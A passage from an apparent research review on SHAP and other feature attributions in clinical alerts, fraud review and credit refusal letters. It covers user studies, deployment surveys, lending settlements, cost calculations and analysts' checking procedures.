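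Clinicians' confidence rose in both experiments that compared it, but accuracy did not clearly improve in either. The fraud reviewers responded in much the same way. There is no sign that explanations saved clinicians time, though time measures only part of workload. Clinicians in the blood study found the system no more complex with the SHAP chart than without it.

### Which displays clinicians prefer

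Clinicians who rate several explanations often prefer SHAP. In a pilot for *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten heart specialists and internal medicine physicians rated SHAP charts summarising a whole model at 4.5 out of 5. They rated LIME at 3.1, and one participant called it too technical for routine use.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, compared three ways of explaining predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed. Two of them, SHAP and AraucanaXAI, explained the same gradient-boosted model. AraucanaXAI fits a small decision tree to cases similar to the patient's, and clinicians can read the tree as if-then rules. The third came from a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that represents how features depend on one another. Ten clinicians, half from emergency medicine and half from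 infectious diseases, preferred SHAP overall for its simplicity. But when the researchers gave the same cases to pairs of clinicians, one from each specialty, no pair reached even moderate agreement in their ratings of any method.

Researchers who had built a model to predict when intensive care patients would need a breathing tube tested three SHAP displays of ten measurements over seven hours. They recruited 206 clinicians through the online panel Prolific to answer comprehension questions and rate the displays. The clinicians preferred a heatmap designed for the task to a bar chart and to a plot of opposing forces. Ward teams watch how measurements change, which an ordinary SHAP list for a single moment doesn't show. The clinicians' preference does not show that the heatmap would lead to better decisions about breathing tubes.

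The words in an explanation may matter more than the calculation behind them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of QCancer, which estimates a patient's risk of cancer, on medical students and members of the public. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which reports how much the risk would change if one feature returned to a healthy reference value. For an invented 65-year-old smoker with a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet, the Occlusion-1 text attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. These three add up to far more than the whole risk because, as in the loan example, removing one feature also removes its interactions with the others.

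Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. When Rago and colleagues took format into account, the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart, but the chart version did not. They conclude that format is often the critical factor. This fits the blood study, in which written interpretation added about as much to acceptance as the SHAP chart had. Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP, so it is less clear that text would help SHAP in the same way.

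*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems tested with clinicians, most of which used post-hoc methods. In one study of sepsis predictions, physicians guessed which three features a model had used, then saw LIME's list. At least two of their guesses matched the list in 69% of cases, and 78% of the physicians were satisfied with the explanations. A match shows that LIME's list resembles medical reasoning, but the model could have reached its prediction in another way. In another study, 24 intensive care clinicians received treatment advice with SHAP explanations. Gambetti and colleagues report that the explanations made the system seem more useful. The clinicians varied in whether they ignored the advice, negotiated with it, considered it or relied on it.

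Researchers disagree about how much weight to give clinicians' opinions of explanations. In the intensive care experiment, doctors' ratings of the feature list did not predict whether they followed the accompanying advice, and Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid test. Nicolson and colleagues found that the participants who called the explanations helpful were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved. These results are compatible because the first concerns agreement with a model and the second concerns accuracy. A hospital could reasonably reject a chart that clinicians rate as confusing, but it would need to score their actual decisions before concluding that a popular chart is safe.

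### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

The main safety argument for explanations is that they let a clinician see when a model is wrong, as the loan evaluators seemed to do when an algorithm's reasons were inconsistent. The clinical evidence is less encouraging. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) claims that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The intensive care result shows that the claim about weight is too broad, but few clinical experiments contradict the claim about telling good advice from bad.

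*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test, a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each used a standard model for three cases and a deliberately biased one for three others. Half also saw explanations as highlighted X-rays.

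| Support | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations could have undone more than half of the harm or slightly increased it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is a fair warning to anyone relying on them, but the interval does not rule out a useful effect. The study also used highlighted X-rays, so it cannot settle how attributions from a patient's record would perform.

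Clinicians can often catch dangerous advice by themselves. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated a mannequin with sepsis in a simulated ward. Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Every recommendation came with four explanations, one of them a list of the five most important features. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because it had no comparison group without them. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and doctors might miss smaller errors more often.

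Eye-tracking glasses gave usable recordings for 19 of these doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that the doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors seem to have noticed that the dose was wrong without studying the explanations.

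Clinicians may miss less obvious errors even when the display includes SHAP. Bergomi and colleagues gave each clinician five correct predictions and five wrong ones, and the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. They knew that some predictions were wrong, and they had three explanations of each case. The explanations may not have caused this high rate of agreement. No one judged the cases without them, and the correct predictions came first, which may have built up trust. Some of the wrong predictions may also have been medically reasonable, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. But the explanations clearly did not make the clinicians suspicious of most of the errors.

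He and colleagues tested the reverse situation, keeping the model's advice the same but making the reasons nonsense. For ten patients, they shuffled the contributions among the features, and experts checked that none of the results was medically plausible. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may be because doctors sensibly lost confidence in an absurd list. The result still suggests that a bad explanation can lead an inexperienced doctor away from a good dose.

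The researchers responded by building medical knowledge into the explanation method, which could weaken the safeguard. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed that this combination lowered the next dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added a constraint, the explanation showed that it raised the dose. Experts rated 74.3% of the entries as fully correct once all the constraints were in place, compared with 52.5% before. But they were judging whether the entries agreed with medical knowledge, not whether they were faithful to the model. If the model really had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the clinician could have noticed from the original entry but not from the constrained one.

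## Records from deployed systems: how attributions are used and what mistakes cost

Surveys show that most UK financial firms that use AI also use feature attributions, but they do not show how many reviewers see them. There is even less evidence about the damage bad attributions do. Several lenders have faced legal action for giving applicants false or vague reasons, but no loss is traced to a faulty attribution in the cases below. Any estimate of the cost therefore has to combine published figures with assumptions.

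### Which firms use attributions

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, covered 118 firms. Of those that used AI, 81% used an explanation method, and over half used at least three. The most popular were feature importance, which ranks a model's features overall (72%), and SHAP (64%). Gradient-boosted models were the most common type, at 32% of reported uses.

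These figures count firms rather than decisions, so a bank whose developers once ran SHAP on a marketing model counts the same as one that shows SHAP results to a fraud reviewer with every alert. Having an explanation method did not guarantee that a firm understood its AI, since 46% of firms said they understood theirs only partly and 34% said completely. The Bank of England says this is largely because firms use models bought from other companies.

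In the next survey, published on 26 October 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that the 196 responding firms rated as having the greatest impact, up from 35% in 2024 (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and that 81% relied on contracts and the suppliers' assurances.

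A lender that buys a score may find it hard to check the reasons that come with it. The supplier may treat the decision trees that Tree SHAP needs as a trade secret, and the contract may not allow the many extra model runs that Kernel SHAP needs. If the lender computes its own list of reasons, any difference from the supplier's list is hard to interpret until the lender knows which reference the supplier used.

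The 2026 survey also found that generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The share of high-impact systems fell from 16% to about 7%, although Wraight notes that their number rose. Most of the growth was therefore in uses that firms consider less important. The survey is not evidence that lenders have stopped using boosted trees for credit.

Some firms avoid the problem by using simpler models. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) surveyed 612 banks and other financial companies and found that only 127 were using or developing AI. Most relied on fixed rules or moderately complex models, partly because these were easier to control and explain. Bank executives elsewhere seem readier to give up transparency. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports a survey of 300 executives in 31 countries, of whom 63% would consider a less transparent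 system if it performed better. Two software companies, SAS and Microsoft, sponsored that survey, and executives who would consider such a system may not buy one.

### Who reads the lists

The people who read attributions are often the ones who built the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Engineers used most of the explanation tools they described to look for faults in a model, and few of the tools reached the people affected by the model's decisions.

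Even data scientists could misread the charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists look for faults planted in a model and its data, and surveyed another 197. Participants used either SHAP or an interpretable model that displays a separate curve for each feature. For one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. Participants tended to trust the charts too much, and few could describe them accurately. Some noticed an odd pattern but then found a reason to accept it.

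The study's participants worked with models professionally, so a credit reviewer with an hour's training would probably not do much better. The study is six years old and the software has changed, but in more recent interviews heart specialists needed help with the axis labels on SHAP charts, which suggests that the problem persists.

Practitioners have no agreed way to deal with conflicting attributions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. They mostly relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

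*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts about explanations of a refused credit application, and the experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The SHAP display showed the same result on two charts. The "good credit" chart fell from the average score of 0.70 to the applicant's 0.32, and the "bad credit" chart rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Red means a positive contribution on both charts, so a red bar favours approval on the first and refusal on the second, and a reader who missed the small label would get every reason backwards.

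### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

Intensive-care staff seem less troubled by conflicting lists. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia and showed them two cases in which the prototype had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. The two explanation methods gave conflicting lists of important factors for the first patient. For the second, both listed the vital sign that had set off the ward's alarm but ranked it differently.

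The disagreement did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 described an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. But three participants thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said information out of context might leave him or her less certain.

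This attitude is safe if the clinician always goes to the bedside. But it also requires the alert to be accurate, and nobody knows whether it is when it arrives. Most deterioration alerts are false alarms. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the prediction was right, so the interviews can't show how the clinicians would treat a doubtful alert with a strange list of factors. The participants also said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, so on a busy night they could delay responding to a true alert with an implausible list.

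The interviews suggest that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and more to junior staff than to senior staff. Once clinicians have seen a tool perform well many times, they rely on that record. Seven participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Ten wanted explanations to show something they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, rather than something they already knew, such as the length of a patient's stay.

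### A sepsis alert in five hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. They usually evaluated its alerts within three hours. A clinician who opens an alert sees which findings in the patient's record contributed to it, then confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. The system stores these responses, so researchers can compare them with what later happened to the patient.

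Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, studied two years of use at five hospitals. The system flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that the researchers identified afterwards. Clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts and confirmed 38% of those. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner than for other patients with sepsis.

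*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined deaths among 6,877 patients whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the hospitals had not assigned quick responses at random. Wards that respond quickly may also be better staffed, and clinicians may confirm sepsis sooner when it is easier to recognise and treat. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sells the system.

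Neither result shows much about the list of findings, because everyone who opened an alert saw it. In the interviews for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians said they came to trust the system through experience and colleagues' endorsement, without needing to know much about how it worked. This is close to what the Australian clinicians expected, and it leaves open whether the hospitals would have done just as well with alerts that didn't include the list.

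### Wrong reasons and wrong decisions

A lender can wrongly refuse an applicant or give the wrong reason for a refusal, and either error can occur without the other. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the student lender Earnest Operations made both errors.

The student loan lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that the company had sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which prevented applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. The National Law Review reports that the notices allegedly did not give the real reasons for refusals because of design limitations in the company's system.

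One of Earnest's models used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college, which the state alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The company agreed to stop using both. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions.

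An accurate letter to someone refused under the knockout rule would have given immigration status as the reason, but the refusal would still have been unlawful in the state's view. A SHAP list could not have supplied that reason, because the rule was separate from the score. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a lending process with three algorithmic stages, and an attribution computed for one stage cannot explain a refusal at another. The attorney general's announcement does not mention feature attributions, so it is not evidence that SHAP or any similar method produced the inaccurate letters.

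In 2021 the CFPB sued the online lender LendUp, alleging among other things that more than 71,800 of its notices did not accurately describe the main reasons for refusing a loan. That claim did not depend on whether LendUp should have made the loans. LendUp later agreed to stop lending and pay a penalty, which was set at $100,000 because it could not pay more.

The CFPB found in 2023 that Citibank employees had singled out credit card applicants with surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan" because they associated Armenian Americans with fraud. The employees then gave false reasons for rejecting them to hide the discrimination. The bank had to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to applicants. Better attributions would not have helped, since the employees who wrote the rejection letters already knew the real reason.

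Lenders gave vague reasons for refusing credit before they used complex models. In the 1983 *Fischl* case, General Motors' finance company told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient, and a federal appeals court held that this did not adequately explain the refusal. Lawful decisions can also be poorly explained, as with the Apple Card. After complaints of sex discrimination, New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but that poor customer service and an apparent lack of transparency had undermined customers' trust.

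The federal record that comes closest to addressing attributions is a CFPB examination finding, published in January 2025 in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technologies. Examiners had directed lenders that used complex credit card scoring models to test and validate their methods for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal. This suggests that some lenders could not show that their reasons were right, but it doesn't establish that the methods had given anyone a wrong reason.

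The lack of losses traced to attributions is only weak evidence that they do little damage, because such losses would be hard to trace. A credit applicant sees the reasons given in the letter but not the calculation behind them, and has no second list of reasons to compare them with. A fraud reviewer's screen may not be stored. Settlements usually describe what a company told people but seldom identify the software it used.

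### What a wrong reason costs an applicant

Suppose a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment, and the error alone is enough for a lender to refuse a three-year loan of $10,000 at 12%. Because of a faulty attribution, the refusal letter omits the missed payment and lists high card utilisation instead. The applicant spends six months paying down the cards and applies again. The error is still on file, so the lender refuses again, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at 20%, paying about $1,420 more in interest over three years.

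An accurate letter would have led the applicant to dispute the record, which the bureau normally has to investigate within 30 days. The applicant would probably have had the cheaper loan about five months before the second refusal. Paying down the cards saved card interest but did nothing about the refusal. Other lenders use the same bureau's records, so the error may also be why the second loan was so expensive.

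The Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012 on 1,001 consumers who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and for 5% a correction raised the score enough to make a cheaper loan likely. People refused credit because of a credit report can request a free copy within 60 days, so a careful applicant may find the mistake anyway, but the reasons in the refusal letter show where to look.

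If a lender refuses 100,000 people, their total loss could be modest. If 5% have a serious error on file, 10% of their letters omit it, and half of those applicants would otherwise have disputed it, 250 people lose the chance to correct their record. At $1,420 each, the loss is $355,000, or $3.55 per refusal. A lender that looked only at that average could easily dismiss the harm to those 250 people. Only the 5% figure comes from a source, and it describes consumers in general, so the rate among refused applicants may well be higher.

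### What a lender can owe

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can sue for actual damages, meaning the loss that the violation caused. This loss is hard to prove when the letter gives a wrong reason, because the lender might have refused the loan even if the letter had been accurate. The applicant in the example would have to show that an accurate letter would have led to a correction and then to an approval.

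A court can also award punitive damages of up to $10,000 to an individual. In a class action, the total cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large bank sent misleading letters to 20,000 people, they could receive at most $25 each in punitive damages. For a lender worth $30 million, the limit would be $300,000, or $15 each. Neither limit applies to actual damages or to the legal fees that a losing lender must pay. Applicants generally have five years to sue.

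Under Regulation B, a lender is not liable for an inadvertent error in a notice if it can show that the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical, was unintentional, and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The lender must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. The official comments list calculation errors and computer malfunctions as examples but exclude errors of legal judgement.

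A bug that swapped two columns in the SHAP output might qualify for the defence if the lender had tested its software. A lender that had never checked its attributions would have trouble showing that it had reasonable procedures. The defence would be weaker still for a badly chosen reference, because the choice was deliberate and the software ran as specified.

Government penalties can far exceed the limits on punitive damages in private lawsuits. Before adjustments for inflation, the CFPB can seek up to $5,000 a day for a violation, $25,000 a day if it is reckless and $1 million a day if the company knows about it. Citibank's $24.5 million penalty was 49 times the most that a class of applicants could have won in punitive damages. But that penalty was for deliberate discrimination, and a lender that made an honest mistake with an attribution could expect much more lenient treatment.

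### Missed fraud, declined customers and reviewers' time

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud in 2024 and that banks stopped a further £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud. When criminals trick a customer into sending a payment, UK banks must usually refund up to £85,000, split between the sending and receiving banks. A reviewer who wrongly clears one large transfer can therefore cost the two banks more than the reviewer earns in a year.

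LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated in its *True Cost of Fraud Study* (2025) that each dollar of fraud costs US merchants $4.61, including fees, labour and replacement goods. The company sells fraud prevention tools, so it has an interest in a high figure.

Estimates of false declines are rougher. *Future Proofing Card Authorization* (Javelin Strategy & Research, 2015) put wrongly declined US card payments at $118 billion a year, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. Sales material has long cited this 13 to 1 ratio, but it compares the face value of payments, and much of the $118 billion was never lost. If half the customers paid another way and retailers made a 20% margin on the rest, the lost profit would be $11.8 billion, close to the cost of the fraud. Applying the LexisNexis multiplier would raise the fraud figure to about $41 billion, making missed fraud the larger loss. The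 comparison depends on such assumptions, so each company needs its own figures, like those the retailer in the fraud experiments used to measure regret.

Reviewers' time costs little compared with missed fraud. In the later of those experiments, SHAP added 16 seconds per payment. For 1,000 payments, that is about 4.4 hours, or $133 at $30 an hour, which is less than the cost of missing one $200 fraud. If 150 of those payments were fraudulent, SHAP would save more than it costs if it raised the share of frauds caught by one percentage point, and a one-point fall would more than double its cost. The delay therefore matters much less to a fraud manager than whether SHAP leads reviewers to the right payments. That is still unknown, because the experiment was too small to detect a change of this size in either direction.

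### The net benefit of acting on alerts

Hospitals can't easily put a price on a missed deterioration, but they can say how many unnecessary responses they would accept in order to reach one patient who needs help. Vickers and Elkin turned this judgement into a measure called net benefit in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). Let *n* be the number of patients, and let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of true and false alerts that staff act on. The threshold *t* is the lowest risk at which staff think a response is worthwhile. Then

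$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, the last fraction is 1/9, so nine unnecessary responses cancel one useful response. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients and staff act on 40 true alerts and 160 false ones. The net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160/9 = 0.0222, equivalent to about 22 useful responses and no false alarms per 1,000 patients.

Now suppose the display adds misleading attributions. Because the factors shown look irrelevant, staff dismiss 8 true alerts and 40 false ones. The net benefit falls to 0.032 − 0.120/9 = 0.0187. Avoiding 40 unnecessary responses is worth about 4.4 useful ones, but the ward loses 8 useful ones. To keep the net benefit unchanged, staff would have had to dismiss 72 false alerts along with the 8 true ones.

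| Invented display | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Share of responses that were needed | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 40 | 160 | 20.0% | 0.0222 | 0 |
| Misleading attributions | 32 | 120 | 21.1% | 0.0187 | 0.0020 |
| Informative attributions | 38 | 100 | 27.5% | 0.0269 | 0.0130 |

With the misleading display, the share of responses that were needed rises from 20.0% to 21.1%. A hospital that tracked only this share would conclude that the attributions had helped. It would also hear fewer complaints about false alarms, and would find the 8 missed patients only if it followed up on the alerts that staff had dismissed.

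The result also depends on the threshold. At 20%, each unnecessary response offsets a quarter of the benefit of a useful one, and the misleading display does better than the alert alone. The two are equal at 16.7%, because that is the share of dismissed alerts that were true (8 of 48). A ward with one overstretched response team might reasonably set its threshold above that, while a ward where responding only requires a nurse to repeat the vital signs would set it well below.

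## Working procedures for analysts and the support for each

An attribution can misdescribe the model, change for no good reason, or mislead an analyst who takes it for a cause or for advice. Each procedure below guards against one or two of these errors. The support for these procedures comes mostly from arithmetic and simulations. None of the experiments described above compared the decisions of analysts given a checking procedure with those of analysts given none.

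### Fix and document a reference near the cutoff

The lender decides in advance which approved applicants will serve as the reference and writes the rule down. The reviewer then checks that the software used that reference to produce the list of reasons. This stops the reasons from changing with a software default. Using approved applicants near the cutoff also makes the list easier to read correctly, because the contributions then explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them.

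Sudjianto and Burakov draw their references from applicants within 0.3 log odds below the cutoff. If the cutoff were a 10% chance of default, these applicants would have estimated risks between 7.6% and 10%. Shanklin and colleagues' reading of the law and the first example in Regulation B's comments both support a band like this. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed how often the choice of references within the band changes the leading reason, but not whether applicants or reviewers act better on one set of reasons than on the other. A lender could therefore document a reference and apply it consistently even if it is a poor one.

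This procedure mainly adds paperwork for a large lender, but a small lender may have too few applicants in the band. The band contained at least 2,199 applicants in each run of the simulation, but only 45 to 76 when Sudjianto and Burakov used about 9,400 real home-equity credit records. Lenders also have to record the model version, because recalibrating or refitting the model changes who falls inside the band.

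### Group fields that belong together

The reviewer should see card balance, limit and utilisation as one entry in the list of attributions. Grouping them keeps the calculation from scoring borrowers who could not exist, such as one whose utilisation doesn't match their balance and limit. Including such borrowers could produce a wrong description of the model. Grouping also stops closely related fields from swapping ranks.

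The software has to switch the whole group at once, because adding up separate contributions can give a different answer. Suppose a high balance, high utilisation and a missed payment together add 1.2 to the log odds, but any one or two of them add nothing. If the software treats each field separately, each gets 0.4, so balance and utilisation total 0.8. If it treats those two as a group, the group gets 0.6 and the missed payment gets 0.6. Geng and colleagues add up the contributions of the home ownership columns, a shortcut that is exact for Baseline Shapley only if no interaction involves more than two columns.

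With six groups, each reference takes 64 model runs, so 50 references take 3,200, which is little work for a computer. The reviewer still has to word the reason. A positive contribution from the card group could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and the reviewer has to compare the applicant with the references to find out which.

A feature that summarises other features causes a related problem. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained a credit model that used both a loan grade and a record of past default. The grade ranked second of 17 columns and past default ranked 16th. They attribute this to overlap, since the grade already reflects the borrower's credit history. A letter based on that ranking might never mention the earlier default. "Loan grade" would also be a poor reason to give, since the applicant cannot check it without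 knowing what went into it.

### Retrain the model and flag reasons that change

A validator trains perhaps 25 versions of the model, each with a different random seed and a different sample of past loans. For each refusal, software flags the leading reason if fewer than, say, 80% of the versions also rank it first. With 25 versions, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the threshold is rough.

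This addresses instability directly, but a flagged reason may still be true. The reviewer can ignore the flag if the versions are split between salary and bonus, but should open the file if they are split between a missed payment and card utilisation, because the applicant would respond differently to each. The letter must still report the deployed model's reasons, not an average over the versions.

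The retraining tests described earlier gave such different rates that a lender can't predict how many flags it will get. Explaining 25 versions at 3,200 runs each takes 80,000 runs per refusal. A lender could start with a sample and extend the check only if the sample produced many serious flags.

### Replace the stated factor and rescore

*Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from Zest AI, which sells credit models, describes a test of whether a stated reason matters to the model. In its example, an applicant named Marie has a 58% estimated chance of default, and her letter lists recent delinquencies as the top reason. The software replaces her delinquency record with an approved borrower's and runs the model again. Her estimated risk falls to 27%, and delinquencies are no longer her top reason. The software repeats this with other approved borrowers and averages the results.

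Zest tried the test on eight reasons from one of its own models. The average score improved by 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and each reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. The drop in rank is weak evidence, because a factor has little left to contribute once its value matches an approved borrower's. The better scores are stronger evidence, although the average can improve even if the stated reason failed the test for some applicants.

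The test can confirm only reasons that are already on the list, so it cannot find a missing one. Both reasons in Shanklin and colleagues' example letter would pass, although the letter omits the most useful correction. A genuine reason can also fail, as in their other example, where either of two factors triggers the same penalty. Zest rejects "drop one" methods, which choose reasons by changing one factor at a time, because they miss interactions, but its own validation test misses them too.

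A lender can largely fix this by rescoring every group and every pair of groups, including those the letter doesn't name. A lender that uses Nair and colleagues' Baseline Shapley procedure needs no extra runs, because the 64 runs for six groups already cover every combination of replacements, and it only has to keep the results.

### Fraud: follow the lead and log the conflicts

A fraud reviewer can treat the attribution as a lead. If it lists a new delivery address, the reviewer looks up who else has used that address and when the customer added it, then decides from those records. This prevents the reviewer from mistaking a feature's contribution for proof of fraud. It also limits the damage from an inaccurate attribution, because a false lead wastes a few seconds but does not by itself block a sale.

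The reviewers at the online retailer asked for something similar, a screen that made relevant details more prominent. But they received no instructions for using the list in either experiment there, so the results do not show whether this procedure would have improved their decisions.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a problem in criminal justice that fraud reviewers also face. A judge who receives an opaque risk score has to combine it with facts that the score may or may not include. Similarly, a fraud reviewer who notices that two addresses differ can't tell how far the score already reflects this, and may count it twice. The attribution helps if the address mismatch is among the six features on the screen, but the model may still have used it if it isn't shown.

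When the list and the records conflict, the reviewer should log the payment, the listed feature, what the records showed and the decision. The team can later check whether the model is wrong more often in these cases. Suppose 15% of comparable payments are fraudulent but only 8% of those with a conflict are. The team would need about 320 payments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Logging 320 conflicts at 30 seconds each would take under three hours. If only 5% of reviews involved a conflict, though, the team would need about 6,400 reviews to collect them. It would also need to find out whether the payments it declined were fraudulent, for example by calling some of the customers, because a declined payment never produces a fraud report.

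### Clinical work: check the patient before the list

A clinician who sees an alert can check each listed factor against the patient, for example by counting the breaths again or looking for a loose sensor. This catches errors in the data, which even an accurate attribution passes on. Rudin cites COMPAS, a US criminal-risk score with more than 130 inputs. If staff mistyped 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms would contain a mistake. At the same error rate, a ward model with 97 features would have at least one wrong input for 62% of patients. Many ward measurements come straight from monitors, so the real rate may be quite different, but a display of three factors would miss most of the errors whatever the rate. After correcting an entry, the clinician should check the new score rather than assume it has fallen.

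The clinician should also watch for factors that reflect care the patient has already received, such as oxygen, antibiotics or an urgent blood test. If these top the list, the score may mostly reflect the suspicion of the colleagues who ordered them. The alert would then be less informative, though the patient would be at no less risk. Treatment had the opposite effect in the pneumonia models, where effective care made asthma look harmless even though it is dangerous.

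The clinician also should not use an attribution to choose a treatment target. Replacing a factor and rescoring is useful for a refused loan but would be misleading here. Entering a lower concentration of oxygen might well lower the patient's score, but turning the oxygen down could kill the patient. Rescoring works for the lender, who wants to know what its own model would have decided, but it cannot show the clinician what will happen to the patient.

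These checks are based on how the models learn, and the clinical experiments described earlier did not test them. Repeating vital signs takes a nurse a few minutes. Delaying an urgent response to debate the list would do more harm, so the team has to examine the patient first.

### Would a simpler model make the checks unnecessary?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of cases, the analyst can't tell which tenth. She also denies that simpler models are generally less accurate when the data consist of well-chosen, meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical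 grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

Her first argument works well against LIME, which replaces the model with a straight line, but less well against exact Shapley values. Zest replies that these values do not approximate the model, which is true of the arithmetic. However, an exact contribution can still leave out what the analyst needs, as the worked loan example showed.

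Monotonic constraints, which fix the direction in which a feature can move the predicted risk, are a compromise. Boosting software enforces them by rejecting any tree split that would violate them. The resulting model may still contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read, so the lender needs an attribution as well.

McBurnett, Turner and colleagues argue for constrained models in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. They all work at the credit bureau Equifax and favour its own constrained neural network, NeuroDecision. When they first explained the network with a separate logistic regression, the top reasons or their order differed for 95% of consumers, which is good evidence against taking reasons from a model that did not produce the score.

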